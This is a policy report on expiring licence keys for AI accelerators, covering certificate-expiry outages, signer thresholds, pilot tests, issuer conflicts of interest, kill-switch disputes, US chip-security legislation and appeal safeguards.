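Expired certificates often cause outages. DigiCert (2026) found that more than a third of the organisations it surveyed had suffered such an outage in the past year, though it sells certificates and so has an interest in the result.

#### O2, 2018

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in Ericsson software that the British mobile operator O2 used to manage its customers' connections, and the software failed. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to the UK regulator Ofcom's decision on the case, *O2 network outage* (2019). O2 assembled its incident team within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored services in stages so that returning phones wouldn't overload the network.

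Ericsson had built the certificate into the software and hadn't warned O2. O2's acceptance tests did not check for this kind of error, and Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. Ericsson traced the fault to two versions of its software and said it was withdrawing them, according to IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018). Tech Monitor (2018) reported that companies in an estimated 11 countries were affected.

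#### Cisco, 2023

Cisco's *Identify vEdge Certificate Expired* covers five models of router that link companies' offices. A root certificate that the routers relied on expired at 6:57 a.m. UTC on 9 May 2023. Cisco's example is a router whose own certificate was valid until 2038, which didn't help because the root certificate had expired.

Routers that lost contact with their controllers could keep passing traffic until a timer ran out, as long as they stayed on. Restarting a router reset the timer and left the router unable to reconnect. To fix it, staff had to reach it without using the failed network, set its clock back to 5 May, wait for it to reconnect, correct the clock and install new software. Cisco doesn't say how many routers were affected or how long the outage lasted, but it was still revising its upgrade instructions on 13 May.

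#### VMware, 2008

VMware makes software that runs many virtual machines on one server. In *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), VMware explains that its developers left a time limit from a test version in the final release. Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008) quotes the company's chief executive as writing that the licence expired when a server's clock reached midnight on 12 August 2008. Customers could no longer start virtual machines or move them between servers. Virtual machines that were already running were not affected, according to eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008).

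VMware suggested setting the clock back as a temporary fix, but warned that this could break databases and mail servers. It aimed to release a patch by 6 p.m. that day. When a customer asked for a patch that would open a "licensing backdoor", VMware replied that there was none. It blamed the fault on a gap in its testing. InternetNews' *VMware May Be Hit Hard by Hypervisor Error* (2008) reports that the update had come out only at the end of July. Customers who waited a few weeks before installing it therefore avoided the fault.

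#### Google, 2025

In March 2025, two models of Chromecast, a device for playing internet video and audio, stopped working properly around the world. Google told PhoneArena that the certificate authority it used to authenticate the devices had expired (*Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?*, 2025). Google (2025) acknowledged the problem on 10 March and on 13 March began sending out a fix that it expected to reach all users the next day.

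Many owners had already tried a factory reset, which left their devices unable to complete set-up. They had to wait for a new version of Google's phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March. Some users avoided the wait by setting their phones' clocks to a date before the expiry. Google doesn't say how many devices were affected.

### What carries over to accelerators

People fixed three of these four failures, at least temporarily, by setting a clock back, which a guard processor has to prevent. The issuer therefore needs a signed alternative ready before a failure occurs, because staff at the site won't be able to improvise one.

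Restarting, the first thing most people try, also made the problem worse for Cisco's routers and VMware's virtual machines, as a factory reset did for the Chromecasts. An accelerator with working keys may be able to run for days more, but it loses that time if it restarts without a valid clock or approval. The guard processor's warning should therefore include an instruction to staff not to restart or reset anything.

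The approval's end date is probably less dangerous than dates nobody expects to update, because daily renewal would soon reveal a mistake in it. Nobody was expecting to renew O2's certificate. A guard processor could contain similar dates in its identity certificate, its time servers' keys or a forgotten test setting in its firmware. Existing accelerators already depend on such dates. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists expired certificates among the reasons a GPU may fail attestation, the check that it is genuine and runs known firmware.

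The simplest way to avoid a hidden expiry date is to remove it or ignore it. For another set of device certificates, Cisco changed its software to accept genuine ones regardless of their expiry date. This would be a good rule for device identities in a link-key design, because an accelerator is still the same device after ten years. Approvals should still expire, and they can do so even if the device's identity does not.

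Faults can also depend on how long a machine has been running. Google Cloud's *Known issues* warns that firmware faults in NVIDIA's B200 GPU may interrupt work on machines that have run for over 65 days, and recommends a reset at least every 60. If all the machines in a cluster started on the same day, they would reach the limit together. Resets would also be a problem for any guard processor that erases its keys at a restart, because each one would require a reply from the issuer.

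In other ways the comparison with O2 overstates the harm. A training site that saves its work would mainly lose time. With 100,000 accelerators, a 23-hour outage would waste 2.3 million accelerator-hours, about 7% of what Llama 3's largest model took to train. A site serving users is closer to O2's position.

Each company could write and release its own fix, but an issuer made up of several governments might need all of them to sign, and they might suspect that the supposed fault was an excuse to weaken the rules.

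### Remedies and what they give up

| Remedy | Faults it covers | Enforcement it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing days before the end | Missed messages and short issuer outages | The margin adds to the stop delay |
| Staggered end dates | Loss of a whole service at one moment | After a refusal, accelerators stop over several days instead of together |
| Several independent signers | One signer offline or without its key | A majority can approve what the others oppose |
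| Backup signing keys | Loss of the main key | Thieves have a second set of keys to target |
| Emergency extensions | A long issuer outage | The whole extension, if an operator gets it early |
| Spare guard processors | Hardware failures | Little, if two out of three must agree |

Early renewal is the easiest remedy and should come first. Renewing four days early would cover an issuer outage as long as O2's with three days to spare. Early renewal doesn't help with a hidden date, because the guard processor can't detect the problem until that date arrives.

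Staggered end dates help a service that can run on fewer accelerators, but not a single training job, which stops at the earliest date. They also give some warning. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and 1% of the approvals end a week before the rest, a fault in the approval process cuts off 1,000 accelerators while the other 99,000 have a week left.

An expiry date built into the firmware is the same for every guard processor, but the issuer could find it by keeping a few of these processors in a laboratory with their clocks set 30 days ahead and trying every approval and firmware version on them first. This would probably have caught the VMware fault before the update was released. A gradual rollout over a few days would have missed it, because the software worked for about two weeks. The laboratory processors don't weaken enforcement as long as they aren't connected to usable accelerators.

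#### How many signers to require

Adding signers can make the issuer more reliable or less, depending on how many have to agree. The figures below assume five signers, each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Chance that the issuer can't sign | Signers an attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in 10 billion | One |
| Any three | 1 in 100,000 | Three |
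| All five | 1 in 20 | Five |

Requiring all five signers to approve each renewal makes the issuer about five times as likely to be unavailable as a single signer would be. If any one signer can approve renewals, the whole scheme is only as secure as the least careful signer. Three out of five looks like a sensible compromise for routine renewals, though the states in an agreement may insist on a veto for political reasons. The numbers hold only if the signers run different software in different places, because five copies of one program with the same date error would fail together.

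#### Losing or replacing a key

Petrie recommends physical access controls and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing and using keys. He also suggests a different signing key for each batch of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. This would also help if a key were lost. If 100,000 accelerators were split into ten equal batches, permanently losing one key would strand 10,000 of them.

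A backup key is useful only if guard processors already trust it, so the manufacturer has to install the key's public half from the start. To make the backup key less valuable to a thief, the processors could accept it only for short approvals, perhaps a week long, and for an order that installs a new main key.

If a key is stolen, the issuer must choose between stopping the thief immediately and keeping every compliant site running. If guard processors stop trusting the old key at once, any site that hasn't received the new one loses its approvals. If they accept both keys for a month, the thief can keep using the stolen one during that time. Connected sites can switch within a day, so the issuer could set a short deadline for them and a longer one for sites that depend on couriers.

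#### Emergency extensions

The signers could prepare an extension in advance, encrypt it and give the key to several trustees, who would release it during a long outage. A seven-day extension would give the issuer another week for repairs, but it would also give every defiant operator another week. It should apply only to accelerators whose approval was valid on the day the outage began, so that it doesn't revive those the issuer had already refused. Each guard processor should accept a particular extension only once.

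Someone who bribed or robbed the trustees could release the seven-day extension early. A large training cluster might do a lot of harm in that time, so such sites should perhaps get a one-day extension or none.

#### Spare guard processors

Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guard processors from different manufacturers, which compare their results and follow the majority. If each has a 3% chance of failing over a three-year life and nobody can replace it, the chance of losing two or more is:

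3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%

In a cluster of 100,000, about 265 accelerators would be stranded over three years instead of 3,000. An attacker would also have to compromise two guard processors rather than one.

If any one of the three guard processors could keep the links open, even fewer accelerators would be cut off, but an attacker would need to compromise only the weakest. If all three had to agree, one compromised or broken processor could shut down the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several suppliers creates this risk of sabotage. Extra processors also don't help if all three run the same faulty firmware.

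### Acceptance tests for a pilot

A pilot should show that the links stay open during a fault and still close when they should. The tests below are illustrative because no published proposal appears to set any. They assume two racks of 72 accelerators, five-day approvals that renew daily, and a 12-hour grace period for exporting saved work. The pilot devices need a way to change their clocks, which the devices on sale must not have.

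| Test | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer outage | Switch off every issuer server for three days during a training run. Repeat, but leave the servers off until all approvals end. | First run: no link closes, and all 144 accelerators renew within an hour of the servers' return. Second run: a complete checkpoint reaches storage, and ordinary traffic ends within 2.4 hours of the correct time. |
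| Wrong clock | Move one guard processor's clock by two days in each direction, then do the same to a whole rack. Repeat with the time servers blocked. | The devices report the fault within ten minutes. With time servers, clocks return to within ten seconds of the correct time in an hour and no link closes. Without them, links close after 24 hours, or at the approval's end if that is sooner. |
| Failed rekeying | In 1,000 key changes, block the new key on its way to one accelerator. | The other 71 in the rack finish the change within ten seconds and exchange data without errors. The one that missed the key rejoins within a minute, and no device still accepts the old key. |
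| Recovery of a whole site | Cut the power for a week so that every approval ends. Remove ten clock batteries and disconnect the network, so that staff have to deliver approvals on a storage device. Reconnect the time servers after an hour. | Within four hours of the approvals' arrival, at least 142 accelerators work and the run has resumed from its last checkpoint. Nobody has set a clock back or installed firmware that ignores expiry. |

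The rekeying test has strict limits because link faults often make training jobs fail. In Cui and colleagues' data, 66% of NVLink errors led to a failed job, even though the hardware automatically resends damaged packets.

The clock test should also simulate every date in the hardware's planned life. One date to check is 19 January 2038, when the counter overflows in older software that stores seconds as a 32-bit number. An accelerator sold in 2034 could still be in use then.

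Testing how an issuer would cope with 100,000 accelerators reconnecting after an outage takes more than two racks, but software can simulate the rest. Salpekar and colleagues tested parts of their system by simulating a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors. The step in which replicas agree on which of them are healthy took nine seconds at that scale. The team reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the step took the same time on the real cluster.

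A small pilot also can't measure rare failures at its normal renewal rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one renewal in a million fails, testers need about three million renewals without a failure. With 144 accelerators, that would take 57 years at one renewal per accelerator per day but about two weeks at one per minute, so the test is practical only if the pilot speeds up renewal.

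Hardware ageing is harder to speed up. If none of 144 guard processors failed in a year, testers could conclude with the same confidence only that the annual failure rate was below about 2%. A cluster of 100,000 could therefore still have more than five failures a day.

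## Who can refuse renewal, and what limits that power

An operator can also lose the use of its accelerators because the issuer decides to stop them. The guard processor is then working as designed, and the question is whether the issuer's decision was right. The links close in the same way whether the issuer refuses renewal because the operator broke a limit on training or because the operator's government is on the other side of a trade dispute.

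An operator with 100,000 accelerators, each earning an assumed $2 an hour, would lose $4.8 million for each day the links were closed. If it won an appeal after two months, it would already have lost about $290 million.

### Possible issuers and their conflicts of interest

The 2024 CNAS proposal left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew licences. The flexHEG reports add a group of states as another option.

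| Issuer | Main advantage | Conflict of interest | Who has most to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Already knows each chip's identity and signs its firmware | Loses sales when it refuses a customer, and could use refusals to force upgrades or hurt a rival | Customers with no other supplier |
| National regulator | Can use intelligence reports and impose penalties | May favour domestic firms or use refusals as leverage over other governments | Foreign buyers |
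| Group of states | No member controls approvals alone, if the rules require several signatures | Each member wants lenient treatment for its own developers, and some may combine against one | States that can't block a decision |

Manufacturers already do some of this work. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. But at a Senate hearing that week, Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million lobbying against his bill to restrict chip exports. Because manufacturers earn money from every chip they sell, they are poor judges of which customers to cut off. A foreign buyer also gains little from having an American company as the issuer instead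 of an American regulator, since the government could probably order the company to refuse renewal.

A regulator has less reason to protect sales, but it may not have the staff to make careful decisions. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, as having a small budget and outdated technology. They doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve this. An overworked issuer would tend to approve everyone or leave difficult cases unanswered, and an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal because the key expires.

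A group of states is the only option that rival powers are likely to accept for each other's accelerators. The states can jointly set the rules for all devices and leave a single government to decide whether a particular accelerator may run. Petrie and colleagues call that government's decision discretionary because it can target one operator, which common rules can't easily do.

Aarne and Petrie mention giving the licensing decision to the government of the country where the device is meant to be used. Foreign governments then couldn't cut off a single operator there, though the operator's own government could. A government could still approve accelerators for its own secret project, and only the joint rules in the firmware would limit what those accelerators could do.

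### How many signatures an extension needs

An appendix to the third flexHEG report describes how states could share control of the rules. In its basic scheme, new rules need every signing state's approval, but a smaller number of states can extend the current rules before they expire. The manufacturer installs the states' public keys when it assembles the device, so a state can't be removed later without its knowledge.

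Unanimity protects each state from the others. Without it, a majority could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to make that country share its technology. The alternative is to require only *k* of *n* votes. A state can then block a change alone only if it holds at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which is four when a change needs seven of ten votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes, so in practice each of them would have a veto anyway.

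When signers must agree unanimously, the state most tolerant of risk determines how strict the new rules can be. Adding signers makes this problem worse and slows negotiations. Smaller states might not join an agreement in which they have no say, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act as one signer.

Expiry adds a second way for one state to block the others. If every version of the rules expired and extensions also had to be unanimous, any state could demand concessions by threatening to let all the accelerators stop. This would be especially dangerous if a state had found a way around the guard processors on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and keep its own accelerators running while everyone else's stopped.

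Suppose that three states, A, B and C, share control. New rules always need all three signatures. The current rules end on 31 March, and the states have to choose in advance how many signatures an extension needs:

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can stop everyone by refusing | Who can secretly keep the old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one state |
| Two | Any two states | Any two states |
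| Three | Any one state | Only all three together, so no signer is deceived |

With *n* signers and *t* signatures required, it takes *n* − *t* + 1 states to stop everyone and *t* states to extend the rules secretly. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of signers, making one abuse harder makes the other easier. Only adding signers can make both harder. With five signers and three signatures required, either abuse takes three states.

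Requiring two signatures out of three looks like the best balance, but Aarne and Petrie point out that two states, A and B, could then make demands of the third, C. How credible this threat is depends on which devices an extension covers, which Aarne and Petrie don't discuss. If it applies to every device under the agreement, A and B can't stop C's accelerators without stopping their own. A and B could still carry out the threat if they had plenty of unguarded chips, but most states would harm themselves by doing so. If an extension lists particular devices, A and B can sign one for their own and leave out C's. Extensions of the rules should therefore cover all devices, even though ordinary approvals name individual accelerators.

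### Secretly keeping the old rules

Suppose an extension needs only one signature. On 1 March, all three states sign new rules that limit the size of training runs. State A installs the new rules in its known data centres. It also signs an extension of the old rules and delivers it only to a secret site with 20,000 accelerators. The guard processors there check the signature and keep working. As Aarne and Petrie note, the processors cannot detect that newer rules exist.

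The simplest remedy is to require more signatures, which brings back the threat of a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest two others.

One safeguard is to make each device prove which firmware it is running and to prevent it from returning to an older version. The other states can then check A's known data centres, but not the secret site, because A can claim that the accelerators there were lost in transit. Preventing a return to older firmware doesn't help there either, since those accelerators never installed the new version.

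The other remedy is to prevent a state from signing two conflicting documents. Each state's signing key would be locked inside its own guard processor, which would give every signature a serial number or time stamp and refuse to sign a document that overlapped with an earlier one. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. But an issuer needs a backup key in case it loses the main one. A state could sign the new rules with one key and the secret extension with the other, unless the guard processors holding the two keys shared a record of what they had signed.

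A public log might be more practical. Major browsers already do something similar for website certificates, rejecting a new one unless it comes with proof that it was submitted to public logs. Guard processors could accept an extension only if it came with signed receipts from several logs run by different states. A could still sign the extension, but B and C would see it.

This idea comes from outside the flexHEG reports, and the arithmetic above still applies to it. A log operator that refuses to issue receipts can block an extension, and enough dishonest log operators can hide one. The advantage is that a log operator should accept any document with valid signatures, so refusing one is plainly a breach, whereas a state that won't sign an extension can always say that it disagrees with the rules.

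A log could also help with a problem raised by Petrie and colleagues, which is that a state may want to prove that it has *not* licensed certain accelerators, such as ones that have gone missing. Proving this is harder than proving that a licence exists, because the state has no document to show. If guard processors rejected approvals that weren't in the log, an inspector could search the log for approvals of those accelerators. This proof would depend on the enclosures staying secure, because a thief who had broken into a guard processor wouldn't need an approval.

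### Who gains from a deadlock

Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite view, that a veto over all operation of the accelerators is desirable. On this view, AI development could affect everyone and might threaten human survival, so perhaps it should continue only while every major party agrees. They think this would be most feasible if accelerators used for research could be separated from those that run finished models. The veto would then stop research without shutting down hospitals or power grids.

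The number of signatures required for renewal decides who benefits when negotiations fail. If one state can extend the rules, a deadlock leaves the old rules in place, which suits the state that wants fewer restrictions. If extensions must be unanimous, a deadlock stops the accelerators, which suits the state that is most worried about AI or furthest behind. The number is therefore largely a policy on AI risk, and states will argue about it as one.

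A cautious state might not gain much from its veto, however. If it used the veto often, other states would have a strong reason to build chips without guard processors, and would be more likely to look for ways around the guards they had. The veto seems most useful if everyone expects the state to use it rarely.

A deadlock could also leave a security flaw unrepaired. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could secretly find such a flaw, then refuse to sign the update that fixes it. It would then be the only state free of the rules, which might provoke the others to take drastic action. They think even the possibility could make this type of agreement unacceptable to important states. Allowing a majority to sign security fixes would help, but someone would have to decide which changes count as fixes.

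#### Guaranteed computing as a limit on the issuer

A baseline ruleset would let some uses continue without approval, which would reduce what anyone could gain by refusing renewal. Petrie and colleagues compare such a ruleset to a bill of rights. If it permits all computation on small enough clusters, no issuer can censor small models everywhere or cut off a university department completely.

Aarne and Petrie argue that a baseline allowing most uses other than research and development could also make agreements easier to negotiate. With that baseline, the states might not need a separate way to extend the rules. They might also accept majority voting, since a state that disliked a new rule could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would agree to risk being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

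The list of workloads that the baseline permits needs the same signatures as new rules. If a state could add to the list alone, it could permit its own large training runs and undermine the common rules.

Early versions would probably lack a baseline, so the issuer would have the most power before anyone had seen how it used that power. Aarne and Petrie mention another protection, a ratchet that lets rules become only more permissive. The easiest way to build one is to let operators ignore any update they dislike, but that is incompatible with expiring keys if renewal depends on installing updates. Early users would have to rely on legal protections and on the procedures described below.

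### The dispute over kill switches

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's objections in an August 2025 post. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers, and that good security avoids any single weakness that could shut down a system. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project that encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities recover the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned it. In Reber's view, features such as remotely erasing a lost phone are different because they are optional and the user controls them.

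Part of this argument doesn't apply to expiring keys, because they involve no "off" message for a hacker to steal or imitate, and a stolen signing key is mainly useful for keeping accelerators running. Petrie and colleagues would also keep the part that destroys secrets after tampering separate from the guard processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

But Reber's broader point stands, because an attacker who disabled the issuer or misused a stolen key could still cut off compliant operators. Requiring several signers would make such attacks harder, but not impossible. A buyer who wants none of the policy benefits is right to see the whole system as an added risk.

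The industry's claims about feasibility deserve more scepticism. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called proposed requirements for tracking chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Location checks are much easier to build than link keys, so this is only weak evidence about whether NVIDIA could build an interlock.

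#### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator referred to American proposals for tracking chips and to claims that remote shutdown technology was already mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors.

The episode shows that suspicion of a kill switch can by itself harm a manufacturer. Supporters of flexHEG would reply that their design is open to audit, so a buyer could check that it had no hidden controls. But the audit would also confirm that the design has a disclosed kill switch, and the buyer would still need to know who holds the keys.

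The buyer's government could hold one of the keys. If any one of several major states could sign a licence, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, no foreign government acting alone could disable the buyer's accelerators. This arrangement would be useless for export controls, because the United States couldn't use it to stop chips that China was willing to license. A designer has to choose between a system that enforces one country's restrictions on another and a system that both would accept. This may be the main reason the export-control and international versions of the idea shouldn't share an issuer.

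Buyers might also fear a flaw planted in the guard processor. Aarne and Petrie consider a plan in which each of two rival blocs builds the protective enclosures for the other's chips. They reject the same arrangement for the guard processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's accelerators. They suggest instead using two processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match. In their example, this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, though either could still lock the device.

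#### Theft of the issuer's keys

The public log would also help if a thief used the issuer's keys to forge approvals and sell them to smugglers, because a forged approval would work only after it appeared in the log. The issuer could compare the log with its own records every day and find any approval it hadn't issued.

### The case for limits that can be enforced

Supporters of enforcement point first to the weaknesses of the alternatives. Location checks and inspections only detect violations, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, so someone still has to investigate and punish them. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, non-working copies with realistic labels and serial numbers allegedly took the place of servers that had already left.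 One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Expiring approvals would have made fake servers less useful. The real accelerators would have needed renewal wherever they were, and the issuer could have asked for proof of each one's identity. The smugglers would then have had to keep relaying renewals to a hidden site without anyone noticing, or break into the enclosures.

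Petrie and colleagues argue more generally that punishment won't deter everyone, because some terrorist groups don't fear it and a powerful state may be able to resist it. An accelerator that stops by itself when its approval expires doesn't depend on deterrence. Refusing renewal can also help settle disputes about missing hardware. If a government says a shipment of accelerators was lost, the other parties don't have to rely on its word, provided they can verify that nobody is renewing those accelerators' approvals.

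Many proposals for international agreements include controls of this kind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four include kill switches, three include firmware-based offline licensing, and six include at least one of the two. Four would also require an authority's approval before certain training runs.

This is evidence of interest among people who want such agreements, not among governments. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest that expiring keys may be less essential than they seem, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored data centre from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden accelerators to fail first, especially if small clusters become powerful enough to be dangerous. Expiring keys would help with guarded accelerators that disappear after sale, but not with the millions of chips already in use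 that have no guard processor.

Offline licensing could replace some inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it reduces the need for people on site, which might make an agreement cheaper and less intrusive.

#### Whether enforcement makes an agreement more stable

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to study whether two rival blocs would keep to an agreement on AI. Each bloc can cooperate or defect by racing ahead. The first to defect has a better chance of winning the race, but racing also risks a catastrophe that harms both. They find that a 10% perceived chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in the agreement if each side values winning only about 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power, and if defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning.

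These numbers are assumptions, and a leader who thought winning was worth three times as much would probably reach a different conclusion. The comparison between types of agreement is more useful. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced automatically by hardware, even though automatic enforcement is meant to keep states from suddenly abandoning the rules. If one side broke a verification-only agreement, the other could respond immediately. Under automatic enforcement, a state that had secretly found a way around the guards would get a head start while the others were still locked in.

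They see one exception, where breaking the rules for a few hours could give a state a decisive advantage. There would be no time to respond, so prevention would matter more than detection. In 2025 they didn't find this very plausible. The exception matters more the faster AI systems improve, but the advantage would have to come very quickly. For now, the case for enforcement looks stronger against smugglers and companies than between great powers.

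### What US law requires in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no US law requires AI chips to have a remote off-switch. The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031.

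On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add this bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but its final wording was not yet public on 4 December.

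The best guide to the wording of the Chip Security Act is a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it doesn't have to be part of the chip. The options include periodic audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and measuring how quickly a chip responds to a server at a known location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version because the audits are optional and needn't be unannounced.

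A chip that fails such a check keeps working, but the amendment lets Commerce require companies to report to BIS when they can't confirm that a chip is where it should be.

The amendment also provides that nothing in it may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places. An expiring link key would almost certainly count as a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions.

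This clause rules out a duty to require kill switches but doesn't prohibit them, so a manufacturer could still build expiring keys voluntarily. The amendment preserves Commerce's other export-control powers, so the department might try to make expiring approvals a condition of particular export licences. The amendment also tells Commerce to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and allows the department to require some of them later. It is unclear whether that permission could include an off-switch. A company fighting such a requirement would cite the clause as evidence that Congress didn't want one.

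| Measure | Position under the June 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | Required within a year, unless Commerce grants a waiver |
| Location checks that need new hardware | Commerce has no duty to require them |
| Remote disablement, including expiring keys | Commerce has no duty to require it; no express ban |
| Expiring keys that a manufacturer adds voluntarily | Not addressed |
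| Any measure for chips inside the United States | Outside the amendment |

A national system of expiring approvals would therefore need a different law, particularly if it covered American data centres.

The amendment would also make refusals harder to challenge in court. It adopts the procedures of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law on how agencies make rules and courts review them. Constitutional challenges would remain possible. If Commerce or BIS became an issuer under this law, an operator couldn't count on a judge to examine whether a refusal was reasonable, and any right to an appeal would have to come from another source.

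### Safeguards that a designer can build in

Some protections can be part of the renewal protocol itself. Petrie and colleagues say that authorities should ideally be able to prove how they have used their discretionary powers, but the flexHEG reports don't set out a procedure for refusals. The procedure below was derived for this report, and its numbers are illustrative.

The issuer has to answer every request with either an approval or a signed refusal. Otherwise it could cut off an operator and blame a technical fault. Operators would submit requests through the public log, so that neither side could lie about whether a request had arrived. If the issuer hasn't answered within 24 hours, the operator can go straight to the appeal panel.

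A refusal should specify the rule that the operator allegedly broke, the accelerators concerned and the evidence, because an operator that doesn't know what it did wrong can't correct it. If some evidence is secret, the panel should be able to see it even if the operator can't.

The issuer gives 14 days' notice before refusing renewal for an ordinary violation, such as a late report, and keeps renewing approval during that period. It can refuse immediately if there is an urgent danger, but the panel must review the decision within three days. The issuer will be tempted to call every case urgent, so the log should show how often it does.

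The panel can extend a company's approval while it considers an appeal. It has its own signing key, which guard processors trust from the start. They accept this key only for five-day approvals, at most six in a row, and only for accelerators that had a valid approval when the issuer refused renewal. The extensions keep the company running for up to 30 days, since it could otherwise go bankrupt before winning its appeal. A thief who stole the panel's key couldn't use it to revive smuggled accelerators whose approval had ended long before.

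A public log would record approvals, refusals, reasons and appeal decisions. Classified sites could appear as fingerprints that reveal nothing by themselves but that an authorised inspector could match to real devices. Over time, the log would show whether an issuer refused foreign companies more often than domestic ones for the same violation.

The time an appeal takes adds to the stop delay, and thirty days is long enough for a large cluster to finish a major training run. During an appeal, the panel could therefore approve traffic only within each rack at such a site, letting the operator keep serving customers but not continue its largest runs. A small research cluster could continue as normal.

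The choice of panel members matters as much as the protocol. If the same government appoints the issuer and the panel, an appeal in a political dispute is unlikely to change much. In an international agreement, the states could choose members from several countries and require, for example, three of five to sign. A manufacturer acting as issuer could agree to outside arbitration in its sales contracts, though its home government might still forbid it to comply with the ruling.

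An approval has to identify the accelerator, because otherwise the issuer couldn't refuse one operator without refusing all of them. Anonymity therefore can't protect operators here, although it can in some related systems. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest that an accelerator could prove its location without revealing which accelerator it is, so that whoever runs the location server couldn't single it out.
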